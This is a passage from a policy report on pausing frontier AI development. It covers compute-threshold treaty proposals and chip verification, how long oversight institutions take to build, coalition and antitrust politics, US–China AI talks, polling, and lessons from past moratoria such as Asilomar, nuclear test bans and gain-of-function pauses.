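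The 2025 draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The ban is strict enough to cover DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that used about four times the 10²⁴ limit. To enforce these rules, the parties would have to know where existing AI chips are, where new ones go, and whether their owners are running finished models or training new ones. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) outside a monitored facility. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

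A rough calculation helps explain the figure of 16. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and training might use half of that capacity. To reach the banned level, 16 hidden chips would need

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about four years. They would pass the lower threshold in two weeks, but at that scale the danger is presumably much smaller.

This margin shrinks as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a developer would need a ninth as many after two years, and the 16 chips could finish in a little over five months. The draft therefore restricts research into better algorithms too. To verify compliance, inspectors would interview researchers, and governments would rely on whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and colleagues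 think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. They don't like restricting research but consider it necessary, because otherwise governments might eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers.

#### How soon checking could start

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods in three groups. Countries can use the first group without anyone's permission, the second requires a country to let inspectors in, and the third depends on agreements about advanced hardware. Countries could start using them in roughly that order.

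Governments can begin mapping data centres and chip sales before any agreement, and the concentration of chipmaking makes this easier. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). The same brief warns that reports from developers cannot replace outside checks. Physical inspection could start as soon as countries agreed to it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to ensure that declared chips are not moved.

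Hardware that lets one country check another's chips remotely would take longer. In the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and the companies publish all their AI research so that other countries can understand what is happening and enforce limits. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) reports that the plan tracks 98.5% of chips through audited sites and that its verification technology would need one to two years of development. The plan also assumes that people could not gather dangerous amounts of computing power that nobody can track for about ten years.

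Even with good tracking, inspectors have trouble proving that a country has no secret project, and they may learn other secrets while looking. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) treats both as central difficulties. Publishing all research, as Plan A proposes, would leave fewer secrets for inspectors to leak, but it would also give every country the latest methods. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about how easily a country could run a secret project, and that they remain substantially uncertain.

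Verification cannot keep a country in the agreement either. The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues requires a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving and to hand over or disable its large stocks of AI chips during that time. They concede that this is hard to enforce. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. The draft also allows sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against a country that tries to build superintelligence. These provisions will make many governments reluctant to sign.

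They accept that governments are not yet willing to adopt the whole draft, so they propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. In the meantime, governments could train inspectors, run trial checks using satellite images and develop tamper-resistant chips, none of which requires a pause or a treaty.

### What fits into one or two years

Most of the durations below come from actual cases. The last row is an estimate.

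| Part | Case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Access | METR at Anthropic, from pledge to start | About 5 weeks |
| Access | Four assessors at OpenAI, from pledge to signed agreements | About 9 weeks |
| Reporting | Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, to METR's second published review | 2–3 months |
| Sanctions | Hugging Face attack to California's lawsuit | About 4 months |
| Staff | US executive order to more than 200 AI hires | 9 months |
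| Staff and testing | UK taskforce, from announcement to first published results | 13 months |
| Legal power | California's SB 53, from introduction to effect | 12 months |
| Legal power | New York's RAISE Act, from introduction to effect | 22 months |
| Legal power and sanctions | EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement of rules for general-purpose models | 5 years 3 months |
| Verification | Attack on OpenAI's monitoring system by two outside staff | 3 weeks |
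| Verification | Hardware for checking another country's chips | 1–2 years (estimate) |

These cases are favourable in some respects, because AI had the attention of presidents and prime ministers and the table leaves out laws that failed. The access figures show when evaluators first got access, not when they got everything they needed.

Within two years, a government with broad political support could plausibly have a testing agency, evaluators with a legal right of entry, mandatory reports and fines for companies that refuse, but it would have to build them all at the same time. If the law took a year to pass, as California's did, and the agency worked at the pace of Britain's, the first results would arrive after about 25 months if the government waited for the law before setting up the agency, or about 13 if it began both on the same day. Officials can hire and test before they have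 any power to compel companies, as Britain's did, provided the companies cooperate.

Two years would probably not be enough time to finish a comprehensive law with detailed standards, and almost certainly not enough for a fine to survive every appeal. Chip inspections between countries could start in that time, but only if the governments had already reached an agreement. Remote verification would be ready only if the estimate for Plan A is right and engineers began early.

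Most of these parts would take longer to set up than any delay companies have so far accepted. By Lifland's estimates, even Amodei's 60–90-day waiting period would probably gain less than half a year. That is enough time to negotiate access or bring a lawsuit, but less than half the time California took to pass and bring into force a law it had already debated for a year.

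## Building public support and coalitions during a pause

A law that takes a year or more to pass needs supporters who still want it at the end. A lasting limit on scaling would need supporters from groups with little else in common. Company leaders can comply with a limit or fight it in court, and their employees will often be the first to know if someone is cheating. Legislators have to pass the limit, and voters have to make repealing it unpopular. The limit would also need support from allied countries, because Taiwan makes chips using Dutch machines, and from China, because its companies would otherwise gain from everyone else's restraint.

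By late November 2026, people in most of these groups had called for some kind of restraint, but few had given anything up for it.

### What the companies and their employees have backed

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon advance faster than people could understand or control it, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. According to the text in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They wanted the means to slow down if necessary but, as The Decoder notes, did not ask for a pause.

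*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list saved on the first day, with 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Willison counted 1,324 a few days later. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. Almost a quarter of the first-day signatures were anonymous, which suggests that signing felt risky even with executives on the list.

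OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company, but cautiously. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, it wrote that "at some point in the future" AI might speed up its own development so much that the world would need to pace it. The next day, Sam Altman said he had discussed the need for a slowdown, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Amodei went further in September and called for an immediate slowdown. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, though Musk had also called for a pause in 2023 and the race had continued. Demis Hassabis had stepped down as head of Google DeepMind in August to concentrate on AI governance, including the standards body he had proposed in July. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in an essay published on 22 November that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence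 a thousand times smarter than they are. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he wanted researchers to depart from the "default path", but this falls short of a promise to stop.

The companies also disagree about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the same month as the employees' statement, another group published a letter defending these models. Willison points out that Anthropic did not sign the letter and published a response warning that people could use such models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. A limit on scaling would lose some supporters of open models if it also stopped developers from publishing weights, but exempting open models would make the limit easier to get around.

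### Why competitors cannot simply agree to stop

The chief executives of AI companies could break the law by agreeing to pause, even if they all wanted to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those that simply limit output, as illegal without examining their effects. An agreement not to train better models looks a lot like a limit on output. Companies risk fines of up to $100 million, executives risk up to ten years in prison, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

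Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous construction. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and that anyone who wants an exception has to ask Congress. A judge might see an AI pause differently, but a company's lawyers would be reluctant to rely on that.

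Companies still have some freedom under antitrust law. Each can pause alone if it makes the decision independently. They can lobby together for a law, because American courts protect joint petitions to the government. They can also develop safety standards together, though a standard that effectively limited how fast they develop AI would be legally riskier than one for testing models.

The government support that Amodei says some coordination will need could take several forms:

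- Congress could pass an exemption for specific safety agreements. This would be the most secure option and probably the slowest.
- The president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the 1950 defence law that Biden used to make developers report their training runs. Companies that follow such an agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. In 2020, the government used this power to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.
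- The Justice Department could write that it does not intend to challenge a particular plan. This is quicker, but it would not stop a state or a customer from suing.
- The government could order the pause itself. A company that obeys an order has not made an agreement with its competitors.

Three of these four depend on the president's administration, so preparing the legal documents in advance would help only if the president were willing to use them.

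### Whether an industry coalition serves the industry

An exemption would let a few companies decide together how fast everyone's AI improves, and Karpf thinks they have not earned that trust. In his view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which would be free to revise them whenever they got in its way. Anthropic already does the testing and auditing that Amodei wants the government to require of everyone, so a mandate would burden its competitors more. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but notes that Amodei is not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. He also cites former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan's view that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. That would not require a coalition with the companies.

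Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official who oversaw its recommendation on the ethics of AI, welcomes Amodei's appeal but suspects it may be an attempt to pre-empt regulation. She has a similar objection to Hassabis's standards body, because companies would have too much influence over its finances and organisation. She would rather the government called the pause. This would remove the suspicion of self-interest, and the government could use the time to train the experts it needs to examine models before release.

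Amodei replies that Anthropic has argued for regulation for years, even when critics accused it of hype or of trying to capture the regulators. He also wants governments to impose embedded evaluators on companies that would not accept them voluntarily. His November proposal for a law that would let the authorities halt Anthropic's own training is a better answer to Karpf, because it is hard to see as purely a way to hold back competitors. But Anthropic loosened its 2023 promise to pause when keeping it became inconvenient, which is the behaviour Karpf predicts.

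Both critics are persuasive about who should have the final say, but less so about leaving the companies out. Officials would need the companies' records and staff to enforce a pause, and companies that opposed it could delay it in court for years. The companies could help write the rules, as long as somebody else can still enforce them if the companies change their minds.

### Washington and Beijing

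Ramos's preferred pause needs a willing government, and President Trump rejected the need for AI regulation within hours of the industry's September appeal. According to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, he had asked American companies not to slow down so the country would stay ahead of China. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He also called AI "almost completely good" and said people had to watch it.

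Other American politicians want to go further. On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on the laboratories to slow down together. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called coordinated pacing "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe. Meanwhile, the companies were asking the government to let them coordinate. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for an urgent pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

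The Chinese government sounds friendlier to oversight than Trump, but it has not offered to slow AI development either. President Xi Jinping has said repeatedly that AI must stay under human control. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called talks with the United States an "important pathway" and wanted the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump is unlikely to accept a central role for the United Nations.

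When Xi visited Washington in September, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but they couldn't agree on a name for the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council announcing a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both announcements commit the countries to exchange views on risks and benefits. Before the summit, Trump had said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same.

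China's commerce ministry said the two sides had already held their first AI dialogue during that month's trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. On 10 November he said he expected the next talks to cover how to test advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

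Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes no written statement from the talks mentions this. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the governments set the next AI dialogue for 27 November. Shortly before then, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two governments should discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

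An incident channel and shared testing methods would be useful in a later agreement to slow down. They could also help each country develop AI faster with fewer accidents, so two governments that do not want a pause might accept them.

### What voters want, and how much

American voters support slowing AI development much more than their president does. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), Blue Rose Research (2026) and YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, asked about a pause. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a poll question about delayed breakthroughs, and Public Citizen (2026), which campaigns for regulation, collected one about voting.

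| Poll | Date and sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research | 22–25 January 2026, 8,559 people | How people feel about "the current pace" of AI | 57% too fast, 26% right pace, 2% too slow |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026, US adults | How fast AI is advancing | 63% too quickly, 19% right pace, 2% too slowly |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June 2026, Americans | How fast AI is advancing | Too quickly: 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans, 59% of independents |
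| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025, 2,000 US adults | Whether to pause advanced AI immediately until someone proves it safe | Just under two-thirds in favour |
| Axios | 2025, Americans | Whether to build AI slowly and get it right, even if that delays breakthroughs | 77% slowly, 23% quickly |
| Public Citizen | Published April 2026, US voters | Whether they prefer a local candidate who supports regulating AI because its risks are "so large" | 76% yes |

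The first three polls are good evidence that most Americans think AI is moving too fast, whichever party they support. They do not show that people would accept a loss to slow it down. The question about breakthroughs comes closest, but an unspecified breakthrough is easy to give up. None of the questions mentions a lower pension, a lost job at a data centre or China taking the lead. The voting question gives people a reason to say yes without mentioning competing issues, such as prices or healthcare.

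A small minority that cares a lot can also outweigh a large majority that cares a little. Among 100 voters who answer as Pew's respondents did, 63 think AI is advancing too quickly and 19 like the current pace. If 5% of the first group would change their vote over the issue, a legislator who backs a slowdown gains about three votes. If 20% of the second group would do the same, perhaps because their income depends on AI, the legislator loses about four. The 5% and 20% are invented, but a campaign for a pause would need to know the real shares. The Republicans' setbacks in the November midterm elections don't by themselves show that AI changed any votes.

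Opposition to data centres may be a better sign of commitment, because people who oppose one nearby could be turning down jobs and tax revenue. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans oppose new data centres in their area, including the 31% of Americans who strongly oppose them. Many opponents probably object because of electricity bills rather than superintelligence.

Voters who want a slowdown also have little faith in the people who would run it. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly. A pause called by the government would avoid the suspicion that Ramos describes, but many voters would doubt the government's ability to manage it.

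### Whether a pause builds support or drains it

A pause could build support by showing that the danger is serious, because a company that gives up revenue is more convincing than one that publishes another warning. Campaigners would also have more time to organise. But a pause could make the problem feel less urgent, and could give investors and customers who lose money a reason to organise against it.

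Anthony Downs described a similar pattern in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). An alarming event makes the public notice a problem and demand a solution. People then discover what they would have to give up to solve it, and most gradually lose interest. A pause would make people aware of these sacrifices early. Downs also observed that institutions founded while interest is high usually survive after it fades. Campaigners who expect interest to fade should therefore use the first months of a pause to get an agency or a reporting duty established, and leave the details until later.

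An incident can also energise opponents of regulation. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) found that American state legislators introduced about 15% more gun bills in the year after a mass shooting, but in states with Republican legislatures, the laws that passed tended to loosen restrictions. The comparison is loose because AI is much less partisan than guns, but it is a reason to doubt that an AI accident will automatically produce the law its victims want.

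Concern about AI has lasted longer than Downs's pattern would suggest. In the Pew Research Center's regular polls (2026), the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was still 52% in June 2026. ChatGPT had just appeared at the time of the first poll, and the open letter came out before the second, so these figures can't show how much the call for a pause contributed. The polls also measure concern rather than attention, and people can tell a pollster every year that AI worries them without calling their representative.

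The June poll took place before the attack on Hugging Face and before OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks, so it cannot show whether either event changed anyone's mind. To measure how a pause affects opinion, a pollster would have to ask the same people the same questions before and after it, including what they would give up to extend it. Without such data, any claim that pauses increase or reduce public support is a guess.

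Elections to the US House of Representatives take place every two years, so a six-month pause that starts at a random time has a one in four chance of including one. A one-year pause that started in January 2027 would end about ten months before the next federal election, so campaigners could lobby the new Congress during the pause, but voters could not replace it. A pause would have to last about two years to guarantee that it included an election.

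### How far to involve the public, and what to ask for

Rodriguez argues that everyone should take part in deciding how to slow AI, because voters' understanding and demands will shape the rules. One argument for keeping the matter among experts and officials for longer is that voters may demand measures that sound tough but do little for safety. A loud campaign could also turn AI into a partisan issue, as Belrose feared in 2023.

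So far that has not happened. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg centre, says that concern about AI is bipartisan and that either party could benefit by convincing the public that it has the right approach. The consensus is therefore valuable but fragile, because a party that wins votes with an issue gives the other party a reason to oppose it. Keeping the public out would also be risky, because if only executives and officials supported a limit, a new president could drop it without losing many votes. On balance, Rodriguez has the better argument, at least for a pause that must outlast the people who began it.

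Campaigners also have to choose between a broad alliance and a single demand, though the superintelligence statement of October 2025 attracted very different people with a single demand. Its signatories include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and public figures from the left and the right, according to the Center for AI Safety. They want a ban on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Public support is therefore a condition for lifting the ban as well as a means of winning it.

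A broad alliance would also include the many people with more immediate worries. In Pew's June poll, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. But a pause leaves existing systems in use, so it would do little for someone whose employer is already replacing staff with them. Someone who opposes a local data centre might be satisfied if the company built it in another state. Both could reasonably leave the alliance once they had won something else or realised that a pause on scaling didn't meet their needs. The alliance would have to offer them measures that address their own concerns, such as help for displaced workers or a say over new data centres, and each addition would give opponents another reason to vote against the bill.

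## What earlier moratoria in other fields produced

Scientists, governments and companies in other fields have paused risky work to prepare for it, and these pauses provide some evidence of how people use the time. Six such pauses covered recombinant DNA, nuclear tests, research that makes viruses more dangerous, deep-water oil drilling, genetically modified crops in Switzerland, and police use of Amazon's face recognition. Agencies usually finished the rules they could write themselves. Laws and treaties mostly came late or not at all, and most of the pauses lasted much longer than planned.

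### Agencies that wrote their own rules

By the early 1970s, biologists had learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, and some soon began to worry about it. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, lectured in Sicily in 1971 about combining DNA from a monkey tumour virus with DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that about eighty people stayed up until midnight discussing the hazards and prospects of this work.

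On 26 July 1974, Berg and several colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers to stop two kinds of experiment. One put genes for antibiotic resistance into bacteria that lacked that resistance, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. The other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, which are small loops of DNA that bacteria copy. Berg's group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and wanted an international conference early the next year.

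The conference opened on 24 February 1975 at Asilomar in California. NIH and the National Science Foundation paid for it, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Three working groups made a preliminary assessment of the hazards. The participants agreed that researchers should plan containment into every experiment and match it to the estimated risk, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. They could then partly lift the halt after only seven months, as *Trust in Science* describes. NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They have lasted half a century, with many revisions, and NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) only now proposes a replacement.

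The participants wanted strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Some thought biologists could make one in weeks, but Roy Curtiss's laboratory in Alabama needed more than a year. The guidelines applied only to researchers who took NIH money. Members of Congress introduced several bills in 1977 to cover everyone else, but none passed.

Virologists held a similar pause in 2012, after two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes how 39 researchers promised to stop such work for 60 days but stopped for a year. They resumed after NIH had drafted rules for funding it.

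The US government called the next pause itself, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, including one that contaminated samples of a mild flu virus with H5N1. On 17 October that year, it stopped funding experiments that it reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Such work came to be called gain-of-function research. The pause had no end date and would last until the government adopted a new policy.

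The pause did come with a list of work, and Epstein gives dates for each part. The National Academies held public meetings in December 2014 and March 2016. A contractor, Gryphon Scientific, delivered an analysis of risks and benefits in April 2016, and the government's biosecurity advisory board made its recommendations that May. NIH also commissioned an ethical analysis, *Gain-of-Function Research*. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, in President Obama's last weeks in office. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the health department adopted its own framework that December and lifted the pause.

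The whole process took 38 months. The advisers finished after 19, and officials spent another 19 turning the advice into a rule.

Some people doubt the rule was worth the wait. *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025) notes that the new review panel looked at only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. It also says that NIH kept funding gain-of-function research on coronaviruses in Wuhan during the pause, though NIH has denied that those experiments met its definition of the term. Either way, the funding agencies decided which of their own projects to send to the panel, so they had a lot of room to avoid review.

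The pause on deep-water drilling was much shorter. On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill. In late May, the US Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deep-water drilling, which idled 33 rigs. A federal judge blocked the order in June because he thought the department had not justified stopping every operator. The department issued a new order in July, with fuller reasons and an end date of 30 November.

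The department wanted to use the time to make drilling safer, find out whether companies could contain a blown-out well in deep water, and check that there was enough equipment to respond to another spill. Its officials held public meetings in August and September. On 30 September they announced two rules, one on the design and equipment of wells and one on how companies manage safety. The department lifted the pause on 12 October, seven weeks early.

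Companies still could not drill until they showed that they could contain a blowout. Four oil companies had pledged $1 billion in July to build a containment system, and the department approved the first new well of this kind at the end of February 2011. In practice, the halt lasted about nine months. It was expensive for the oil companies, so they had a strong reason to build the equipment quickly.

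### A deadline without enough staff

In May 2025 President Trump suspended gain-of-function research again, this time with deadlines. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) made one body, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, responsible for three pieces of work:

- a revised framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, within 90 days
- a new policy on dangerous research, within 120 days
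- a strategy for research without federal funding, including a proposal for any new law it needed, within 180 days

The 120-day deadline for the new policy passed on 2 September 2025, and the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came out almost 11 months late, on 28 July 2026. The revised framework for DNA orders had still not appeared in August 2026, a year after its deadline, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). Under the July policy, a working group will "explore" what to do about research without federal funding.

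NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that even with the new policy, affected research stays paused until NIH sets its own requirements. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives mid-November 2026 as the planned date, 18 months after the order. The government had also discarded a 2024 policy that universities had already prepared for, and that was due to take effect the day after Trump signed the order.

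The delay has several explanations. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who reviewed drafts for NIH before it let him go in August 2025, told Britschgi that he saw no practical reason for the White House to miss its deadline. In the discussions he heard, people argued mostly about how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the rules on national security grounds. Britschgi adds that the responsible office was also writing the administration's AI policy.

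Staffing cuts probably made all of this worse. The government had given one office a clear task and a deadline, then lost most of the people who knew how to do it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the White House had up to 30 people working on biosecurity at the end of Biden's term, and that at times under Trump nobody there worked on it full-time. A White House official replied that the administration had been developing policy for over a year and considered the Biden-era screening policy inadequate.

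### Rival governments and nuclear tests

A ban on nuclear tests needs the agreement of governments that do not trust one another, as a joint pause on AI would. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a test ban in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and by early November all three had stopped testing. The Americans and the British had offered to stop for one year, but none of the three governments tested again for almost three years.

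Their experts had met that summer and designed a network of about 170 monitoring stations on land. But data from recent American underground tests showed that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The Western governments wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet government saw inspections as spying. The negotiators never agreed on how many visits to allow. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

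The pause led to useful research but ended without a treaty. In 1959 the American government started Project Vela, which paid for better ways to detect nuclear explosions and for a worldwide network of seismographs. In 1963, nearly two years after the pause ended, the three governments banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where they could detect violations without visiting each other's territory. The ban left out underground tests.

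The second halt to nuclear testing went much better. President Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in October 1991, and a year later Congress passed a nine-month halt to American ones. After that, the US government could carry out up to 15 tests to check that its weapons were safe and reliable, but none after 30 September 1996 unless another country tested. Congress also required the president to plan for a worldwide ban by that date. President Clinton extended the halt several times and never used the 15 tests.

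The governments negotiating in Geneva finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty just in time, and it opened for signature on 24 September 1996. They built on the work of an international group of scientists that had studied how to detect tests since 1976 and had held several large trials in which countries exchanged seismic data. The end of the Cold War also helped the treaty more than any pause in testing could have.

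American weapons scientists had objected that without testing they could not be sure old warheads would work. In 1993 Congress told the Energy Department to find another way to check them, and the department started a programme of computer simulation and laboratory experiments. The programme has cost billions of dollars a year. It met the scientists' objection and kept their laboratories busy, so the scientists had less reason to fight the ban.

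The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force because 44 specific countries must ratify it, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999. The American halt on nuclear tests had nevertheless lasted 33 years when Trump announced in October 2025 that he wanted to resume testing.

### Waiting for a legislature

In November 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops commercially. Scientists could still run field trials. The government then commissioned a national research programme, with a budget of 12 million Swiss francs, to study the crops' benefits and risks.

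The programme would not finish before the ban ran out, so the government opened a consultation on extending the ban by three years, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Extension of moratorium "For GMO-free agriculture"* (2008). The Council's *GMO-free agriculture* (2009) explains that the extension would allow time to develop scientific principles, and the government planned to have the conditions for GM farming ready by November 2013.

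The researchers reported in 2012 that they had found no evidence that GM crops had harmed health or the environment, but Parliament still extended the ban. By 2015 the government's reason for extending it had changed. It said it needed until 2021 to work out how to protect GM-free farms and consumers' freedom of choice, according to the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements*. In 2021 Parliament granted another four years and asked for a report on how GM and other crops could coexist, according to *Switzerland extends its GMO moratorium, explicitly covering gene-edited GM plants* (2021) by GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops.

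In 2024 a parliamentary committee proposed extending Switzerland's moratorium on genetically modified organisms by two years, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss GMO moratorium to be extended by two years*. The government was drafting a law on new plant breeding methods, but Swissinfo reports that the law would not be ready by the time the moratorium expired. The government asked for a five-year extension instead, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*. Parliament agreed in June 2025 to extend the moratorium to the end of 2030, as the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms* confirms. If it ends then, the moratorium will have lasted 25 years, although it was originally set for five.

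Few people in Switzerland had a strong reason to finish the law sooner. In the 2009 consultation, every canton and all the farmers' organisations supported extending the moratorium, while researchers and some business groups opposed it. Many supporters did not want GM crops, so for them the pause was a success whether or not anyone finished the law.

On 10 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon stopped police from using Rekognition, its face recognition software, for one year. The company wrote in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* that it hoped the year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules", and it offered to help if Congress asked. Groups that look for missing children and trafficking victims could keep using the software.

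Amazon's announcement of the halt was two paragraphs long (BNN Bloomberg, 2020) and did not commit the company to any work during it. Six days later, Congressman Gomez wrote to ask how Amazon would carry out the halt. He also resubmitted questions about the technology that he said the company had largely ignored for almost two years (Gomez, 2020, *Letter to Jeff Bezos*).

Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use* describes a police reform bill in Congress that would have limited federal use of face recognition and banned its use with police body cameras. The House passed the bill in 2020 and again in 2021, but the Senate never did. Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in May 2021. Congress had no particular reason to hurry, because the company had stopped without asking for anything in return.

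### What the finished work had in common

The table compares eight pauses, because the nuclear and gain-of-function cases each include two.

| Pause | Purpose | Length | Work named in advance | Product | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Assess the hazards of new experiments | 7 months | A conference, and guidelines from an NIH committee | Asilomar principles in 1975, NIH guidelines in 1976 | Scientists replaced it with rules on containment |
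| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Negotiate a test ban | 34 months (first offered for 12) | A treaty and a system for detecting tests | Research on detection, but no treaty | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| US nuclear tests, from 1992 | Reach a worldwide ban by September 1996 | At least 33 years (first set at 9 months) | A plan for the ban, and from 1993 a way to maintain weapons without tests | A treaty in 1996, not yet in force, and the maintenance programme | It held until at least October 2025, when Trump announced that he wanted to resume tests |
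| US gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | Decide which experiments to fund | 38 months (no planned length) | Public meetings, a risk analysis and expert recommendations | A funding framework in 2017 | The health department adopted the framework |
| US gain-of-function funding, from 2025 | Replace the 2024 policy | At least 18 months (policy due after 4) | A research policy, DNA screening rules and a strategy for private research | A research policy in July 2026 | It continues until agencies set their own requirements |
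| US deep-water drilling, 2010 | Make drilling and spill response safer | 4½ months (planned 6) | Reviews of drilling safety, containment and spill response | Two safety rules | The Interior Department lifted it early |
| Swiss GM crops, from 2005 | Keep farming GM-free while researchers study the risks | 25 years if it ends in 2030 (planned 5) | A research programme, and later rules for GM farming | Research findings in 2012, but no law on cultivation by mid-2025 | Parliament has extended it to the end of 2030 |
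| Amazon's Rekognition, from 2020 | Give Congress time to legislate | Indefinite (planned 12 months) | None for Amazon | No federal law | Amazon extended it indefinitely in 2021 |

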